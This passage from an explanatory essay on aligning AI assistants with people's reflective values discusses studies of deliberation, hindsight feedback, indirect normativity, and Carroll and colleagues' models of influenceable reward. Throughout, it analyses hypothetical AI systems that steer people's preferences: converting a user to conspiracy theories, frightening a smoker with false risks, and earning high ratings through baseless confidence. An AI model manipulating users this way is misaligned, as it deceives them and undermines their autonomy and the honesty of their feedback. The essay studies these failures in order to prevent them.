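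Each participant then judged 50 new cases. A language model given the conversation predicted those judgments 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a similar model without it, a useful gain from one short conversation. But the participants judged the cases only once, after the conversation, so the study can't show whether reflecting changed their minds. They might have judged the cases the same way beforehand, and the conversation might only have given the model information about their reasons.

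For *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and summarize the value behind each person's answer. Participants then looked at pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. The combined judgments form a map of which values people see as improvements on others.

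Such a map is a model of reflection built from many people's opinions rather than a designer's. About 89 percent of the participants felt the process represented them well. But they were judging changes in imagined people, and nobody checked whether their own values later changed in the direction they had called wiser. Many smokers, for example, would agree that a person who stops caring about cigarettes has become wiser, but would keep smoking themselves.

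### Feedback after the consequences

Another way to improve people's judgments is to delay them. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a television that works with her old games console. The assistant has no information on whether the cheapest model does, but says yes, and she gives the answer a high rating. A week later the television arrives and doesn't work with her console. Training the assistant on her first rating would teach it to sound confident even without evidence.

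Liang, Hu and colleagues, including Fernández Fisac, describe this problem in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, 2025). They argue that immediate ratings depend on people's predictions of how things will turn out, and that an AI can raise its rating by making those predictions too optimistic. In their method, the AI simulates what would plausibly happen next, and the person, or a model standing in for the person, rates the answer after seeing the simulated outcome. In a study with human users, assistants trained this way helped people achieve their goals more often and satisfied them more than assistants trained on immediate ratings.

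Hindsight works well for the misinformed smoker, who underestimates her risk of an early death. If she could see a fair sample of lives like hers, she would learn the risk and get something closer to Sidgwick's emotional forecast. The method depends on how accurate the simulated outcomes are, and an assistant that writes them has some influence over her judgment. It also does little for the better-informed smoker, who already knew what would happen and needed a year to decide how much she minded. If she watched the simulation on Friday, she could still rate it by the values she held that day.

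### Predicting a judgment that nobody has made yet

People can't reflect on every question, so a machine would have to predict most of their considered judgments from the ones it has seen. Language models already predict people's ordinary answers fairly well. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered a long social survey as that person. The models matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

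A model of θ_now should be judged against people's own survey answers, but a model of θ* would need answers that people gave after reflecting. The judgments that Blair and colleagues collected after a single conversation are a modest example. Researchers could collect many more by taking a thousand people through the weekend procedure, then train a model on 800 of them and test whether it predicts what the other 200 conclude. If the model did well, a designer would have evidence that P(θ* | θ_now) was about right for that procedure, those questions and people of that kind. Observing shoppers could never provide that evidence.

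A machine's predictions about reflection are hard to test when they go beyond what researchers have observed. Suppose that 30 percent of smokers want to quit after an hour of reflection, 40 percent after a day and 45 percent after a weekend. In one model of reflection, the figure levels off at about 50 percent. In another, people get over their first reactions slowly, and 80 percent would want to quit after a year. In a third, the effect of good information fades, as the students' habit of checking for circles did, and the figure falls back to 30 percent. All three models fit the data, and only a year-long study could show which is right. No study could settle the question for a θ* that no living person could reach, such as the one Railton's definition requires.

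A short reflection can still be useful, though imperfect, evidence of what a longer one would conclude. Suppose the conclusion a person reached after a weekend matched the one they would reach after a year 80 percent of the time, whatever the year's conclusion was. An assistant that followed the weekend conclusion would then score 0.8, compared with 0.64 for canceling the order without asking. But somebody would have to know how often the two conclusions match to make this comparison.

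Some choices can't be tried first, even for a weekend. The man who is deciding whether to have a child can read, talk to parents and look after a nephew, but he can't try being a father for a month. The best available data come from people who had children or didn't, and the life they chose has already shaped their judgment. Other questions concern situations that nobody has been in, such as how a person would want to divide their time between the real world and a simulated one that felt better. People can discuss these in advance, as the voters in Fishkin's meeting discussed policies that didn't exist yet, but they haven't experienced the consequences of their answers.

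### A very long deliberation

In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), Christiano proposes avoiding the limits of short reflection by defining an AI's goal as the result of very long reflection. He suggests describing a particular person mathematically, along with a simulated setting in which that person has an enormous amount of time and computing power to think. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the simulated person finally writes down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity" for the general approach of specifying how to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Christiano did not think his version solved the problem of controlling AI, but he offered it as a precise goal that might not be terrible for an AI to pursue.

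Nobody would have to run the simulation. The AI would act on its best estimate of the result, which would be a mathematical fact, like a remote digit of pi. It could be nearly certain that the simulated person wouldn't want everyone dead, but unsure what she would conclude about smoking. This approach is attractive for an assistance game because it defines θ* exactly. Once designers have fixed the person, the setting and the starting instructions, the procedure has one output. This also settles whether she hears the argument from dependence before the argument from experience, because she decides what to read first.

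The definition answers these questions but doesn't show that its answers are good. A designer still has to choose which moment of the smoker's life to copy. If the copy starts while she is craving a cigarette, she may spend the first weeks of her unlimited time preoccupied with the craving. Somebody also has to write the instructions, decide whether she has company, and say what happens if she never finishes reflecting.

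A longer deliberation carries more risk. Suppose that each day she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a view, good or bad, that she could never give up. The chance that she has done so is 63 percent after 1,000 days and 97 percent after ten years. She could try to protect herself, such as by keeping earlier copies of herself to consult, but she would be relying on her own judgment about which protections work.

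An AI that pursued this goal would also have to estimate where the deliberation leads, using evidence from people who have reflected for an hour, a weekend or at most a lifetime. The estimate would depend on how its model of reflection extends these short cases to very long ones. If the model assumed that people's values settle quickly, the AI would serve something close to what the smoker wants after a good weekend of reflection. If it assumed that they keep changing, the AI might conclude that her present wishes, and even her wishes after a year's thought, are very weak evidence of what it should do.

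## What happens when the assistant influences the reflection?

The smoker's assistant orders her groceries, answers her health questions and suggests when she might take a weekend to think. Over the months it will probably affect what she concludes about smoking. A designer who aims at what she would want on reflection then has to choose between two definitions of θ*.

The actual θ* is what she will endorse at the end of her reflection, with the assistant in her life. The counterfactual θ* is what she would endorse after reflecting under conditions that the assistant doesn't control. If the assistant has no influence on her thinking, the two are the same.

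Suppose that after a weekend on her own, the smoker would decide to quit with probability 0.64. The assistant earns 1 if it achieves what θ* favors and 0 otherwise. Supplying cigarettes always works, while helping her quit works 60 percent of the time. If she reflects alone and the assistant then does what she asks, its expected reward is 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.744. Suppose instead that the assistant could talk to her all weekend and ensure that she decided to keep smoking. If the designer chose the actual θ*, its expected reward would rise to 1, because she would sincerely endorse the cigarettes it brought. If the designer chose the counterfactual θ*, its expected reward would fall to 0.36, because 64 percent of the time it would be supplying someone who would have quit if left to herself.

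The counterfactual θ* therefore removes the assistant's reason to steer her, but the assistant has to estimate the result of a reflection that may never happen. Once it has talked to her all weekend, nobody can observe what she would have concluded alone, so the designer again needs a model of reflection.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) compares definitions of this kind. In its model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), θ stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they judge the machine's actions, including beliefs and emotions. θ can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the machine does. Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any action at any time, even one taken while the person is in a different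 state of mind. The model doesn't specify which θ's scores count, so the designer has to add an objective that does.

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to his natural state. Taking each step as a day, natural Bob gives a day without the theories 10 and a day with them −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives a day with them 100 and a day without them −100. Showing him the theories therefore costs 100 on the first day, while he still objects, and earns 100 on every day after that. Over ten days, the totals depend on the objective:

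| Objective | Whose scores count | Theories every day | No theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is that day | 800 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| Natural-shift reward | Bob as he would have been that day without the system | −1,000 | 100 |
| Privileged reward, favoring natural Bob | Natural Bob, always | −1,000 | 100 |
| Privileged reward, favoring the conspiracy theorist | The conspiracy theorist, always | 1,000 | −1,000 |

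Final reward corresponds to the actual θ*. It gives the system a reason to convert Bob even if only one day remains, since 100 is more than 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has already affected them.

An assistant that optimizes natural-shift reward, a counterfactual objective, leaves Bob alone. So does one that optimizes a privileged reward favoring natural Bob. A privileged reward judges everything by a single θ*, as does the reflective reading of an assistance game. Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition as an instance, along with the method Evans and colleagues used to correct for impatience. But the last two rows show that a privileged reward protects Bob only if the designer favors the right version of him.

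Someone might object that these numbers were chosen to produce this result, and that if Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would give the first exposure a much lower score than −100. For a system maximizing real-time reward to leave him alone for ten days, that score would have to be below −800, and for a hundred days, below −8,900. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep responding to each other with more extreme scores forever.

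### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. When tired, Diana values a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she values it at 100 and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she was tired and objected.

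Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would want the other system to leave Bob alone. However, any objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Optimizing final reward changes both people, and optimizing natural-shift reward leaves both as they are. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, it may not be possible to find it from the problem's mathematical structure.

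On reflection, Diana would plausibly side with her energetic self and Bob with his natural one, so a defender of the reflective reading could say that θ* supplies what is missing. But the machine would have to know what they would choose. In an appendix on why they don't assume access to a person's "true reward function", Carroll and colleagues describe two ways of getting one. Designers could work it out from people's inconsistent judgments, which runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Or they could put people in a state of mind where their judgments would be free of error, but nobody can reach that state. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a single correct function exists.

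Their argument works well against Railton's full information, but less well against a restful weekend spent considering the facts, which people can complete. However, an assistant can interfere with that weekend, whereas it can't tamper with a result that depends on conditions nobody can reach.

### Why a fixed θ does not prevent steering

In the original assistance game, θ never changes, so formally the machine can't gain by altering what the person wants. But a fixed θ can describe a preference that depends on circumstances, such as wanting food more when hungry.

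Suppose a man who has never smoked would tell the assistant today that he doesn't want to, but after a month of smoking would tell it that he does. The assistant could learn both facts by watching other people, before asking him anything. If it models people as knowing what they want and reporting it correctly, it has to find one θ that explains both answers. For example, a day of smoking could be worth −1 to him for the first 30 days and 1 after that. Over a year, smoking would then be worth 335 − 30 = 305 and not smoking 0, so the assistant would get him to start.

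The assistant wouldn't have changed θ or misread any evidence. The calculation is the same as Bob's under real-time reward, with the change of mind written into the reward function. Asking the man first wouldn't help, because the assistant already expects him to say no.

The mistake is to assume that his later "yes" shows what he wanted all along. But a designer can't just tell the assistant to ignore every preference it helped to create. Someone who dislikes durian the first three times and loves it from the fourth would give the same pattern of answers, and few people would object to an assistant that suggested another try. To treat the two cases differently, the assistant needs another normative assumption about which changes of mind count as finding something out.

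A similar problem arises when a person has preferences about the distant future. Suppose a man of forty says that when he retires he will want to live alone in a cabin, but at seventy he might want neighbors. If the assistant acts on what he says at forty, it may leave him stranded in a place he hates. If it acts on what he will want at seventy, it has thirty years in which to influence what that is. His wishes at seventy also depend on what happens to him before then, since he might want different things as a widower than if he had never married.

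A cautious assistant would keep people out of situations where it is unclear which of their wishes should count. For example, it could advise someone considering a move to a cabin not to sell their house in town. That is sensible advice, but the same approach can't work for aging, which nobody can avoid.

### What would have happened otherwise

Natural-shift reward seems the safest of the objectives because it scores each day by the preferences the person would have had that day if the system had done nothing. But the result depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose the system has already shown Bob the theories once, and it makes a new plan every morning from the state it finds him in. If it did nothing from then on, Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist that day, so the plan is scored by a conspiracy theorist's preferences and showing him more theories earns 100. The same reasoning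 applies the next morning. When Carroll and colleagues let the system replan like this, it keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist permanently. To prevent this, the designer has to start the comparison before the system first influenced him.

The comparison also treats every other influence on Bob as legitimate. Suppose that without the system, his brother would have permanently converted him to conspiracy theories on the third day. From the fourth day on, the system would score its actions as Bob the conspiracy theorist would, so it would show him the theories and have no reason to warn him about his brother beforehand. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that a natural change of mind is not guaranteed to be good.

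It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing, since a news feed has to show something. In another example, which compares clickbait with ordinary news, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a system that ranked items by readers' votes would probably show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

For a household assistant, researchers could make the comparison by giving the assistant to some smokers and not to others, then asking both groups what they want after the same weekend. This is a good way to detect steering, but it measures a group average, so it can't show what one smoker would have decided alone. It would also stop working once nearly everyone had such an assistant, because too few people without one would be left to compare.

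### Serving θ* by changing the person

Even if the designer picks the right θ* and nothing can alter it, the assistant may have a reason to change the person's current preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he was a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life −10.

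An assistant that judged everything by ambitious Derek's preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, even though this would turn him into someone who no longer shared those preferences. His complaints would not change what it did. Natural-shift reward gives the same result, since Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

Another of their examples shows how an assistant might do this to someone with a much more ordinary goal. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He scores his present situation −1. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. By his original standard, this result gets a perfect score of 0. But he now worries about his water and is disappointed to be drinking less than three units, so he scores it −5.

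An assistant could treat the smoker in the same way. If her θ* is to quit, the assistant could falsely convince her that one more cigarette would kill her. She would quit, but her fear and false belief would leave her less like someone reflecting calmly on the facts than she was before.

This happens because the reward function scores what she does and leaves out what happens to her mind. Carroll and colleagues say that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another, and that allowing this might help. The change suits θ*, because a smoker who reflected properly would have views about being frightened into quitting. If θ* includes those views, the assistant has to count the fear as a drawback.

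Derek's case is harder, because he might know exactly how miserable he would be and still want, on reflection, to be a poet. An assistant that pushed him into it would then be serving his θ* correctly, and anyone who objected would have to argue that the wishes he has once he is unhappy also count.

### Endorsement as a constraint

Philosophers have debated the same problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without forcing them. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own later judgment. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing how people judge, so he requires that they approve both before and after. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. But Pettigrew's test also rules out nudging a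 smoker to quit if she objects today, even if she would later be glad to have quit.

*Constructive Alignment* builds something like Paul and Sunstein's test into an AI system's objective. The system estimates the person's well-being and tries to improve it, and the designer restricts how it may do so. One restriction, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be at the end, judged by the preferences they have then. Dissatisfaction is high if they would prefer a readily available alternative.

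Bob's case shows what this restriction does on its own. If the system never shows him the theories, he approves at the end. If it shows them every day, he also approves, but by then he is a conspiracy theorist. If it shows them for nine days and stops on the tenth, he returns to his natural state and is horrified. So the restriction allows the system to convert Bob permanently, but not to convert him and then let him recover. If the system's estimate of his well-being follows his daily scores, it will choose to convert him, because conversion scores 800 and never showing him the theories scores 100.

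The paper therefore adds other restrictions. Under "inner coherence", the system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. This would count against leaving Bob torn between his old and new beliefs, but not necessarily against converting him quickly and thoroughly, which would cause little conflict.

A limit on influence is more promising. The designer compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, and limits both the total difference over time and the difference at any one moment. If converted Bob differs from natural Bob by 1, ten days as a conspiracy theorist add up to a total difference of 10, which a limit of 5 would rule out. The same limit would also rule out ten days of an energetic Diana.

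The paper lets the baseline vary with the setting, so that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. Diana's baseline could then be a human trainer, who would have nudged her as well. But a designer who chose a trainer as her baseline and no intervention as Bob's would already have decided which of them ought to change. The paper says that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction, as the smoker's do. Because the measure compares averages, it can also miss large changes. A system equally likely to push a moderate voter to either extreme would leave the average unchanged.

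"Epistemic integrity" is the restriction that best separates Bob's case from Diana's. The system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs shape their preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, the system can't show them to Bob in a way that makes him believe them. The trainer can still nudge Diana, because a workout doesn't give her false beliefs. The restriction would also stop the assistant from frightening the smoker with an exaggerated risk. Sobel's argument for correcting false impressions supports this restriction.

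Requiring the assistant to keep a person's beliefs accurate gives less protection to a smoker whose conclusion depends on which of two arguments she hears first, because neither argument has to contain a falsehood. The assistant could choose the order without making any of her beliefs less accurate, and at the end she would endorse what had happened. A limit on influence might prevent this, but only if somebody knew which argument she would have heard first without the assistant.

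The last restriction applies when the system is unsure what someone wants, or when their preferences conflict or keep changing. The system should then give more weight to keeping the person's options open, including their ability to change their mind. For the smoker who could reach either of two conclusions, this is a reason to present both arguments and let her choose the order if she has a preference.

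### Acting only where every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, ParetoUD. The system may act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that it can't improve for one of these possible selves without making things worse for another. The rule leaves Bob, Diana and Derek alone. It also doesn't add up scores from different selves, so the scores don't have to share a scale.

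A designer can include reflective preferences in this rule by adding θ* to the list of selves, even if nobody could ever reach it. The assistant then needs the approval of this reflective self as well. The reflective self can veto a plan that all the person's other selves like, but it can't overrule them. This gives reflective preferences much less authority than the reflective reading does, since the assistant couldn't cancel the smoker's order while she still objected. The veto might still be useful where an assistant has persuaded every self the person could become to want the same foolish thing.

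*Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. In their example of an action that passes, Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook, and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both of these future selves and the undecided Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

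The woman with two job offers might be in the same position, if she would be happy with whichever job she took and hated being undecided. The rule would let her assistant push her toward either one. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily and leave better ways of choosing to future work. In her case, the assistant would pick her career, and the person she became, more or less at random.
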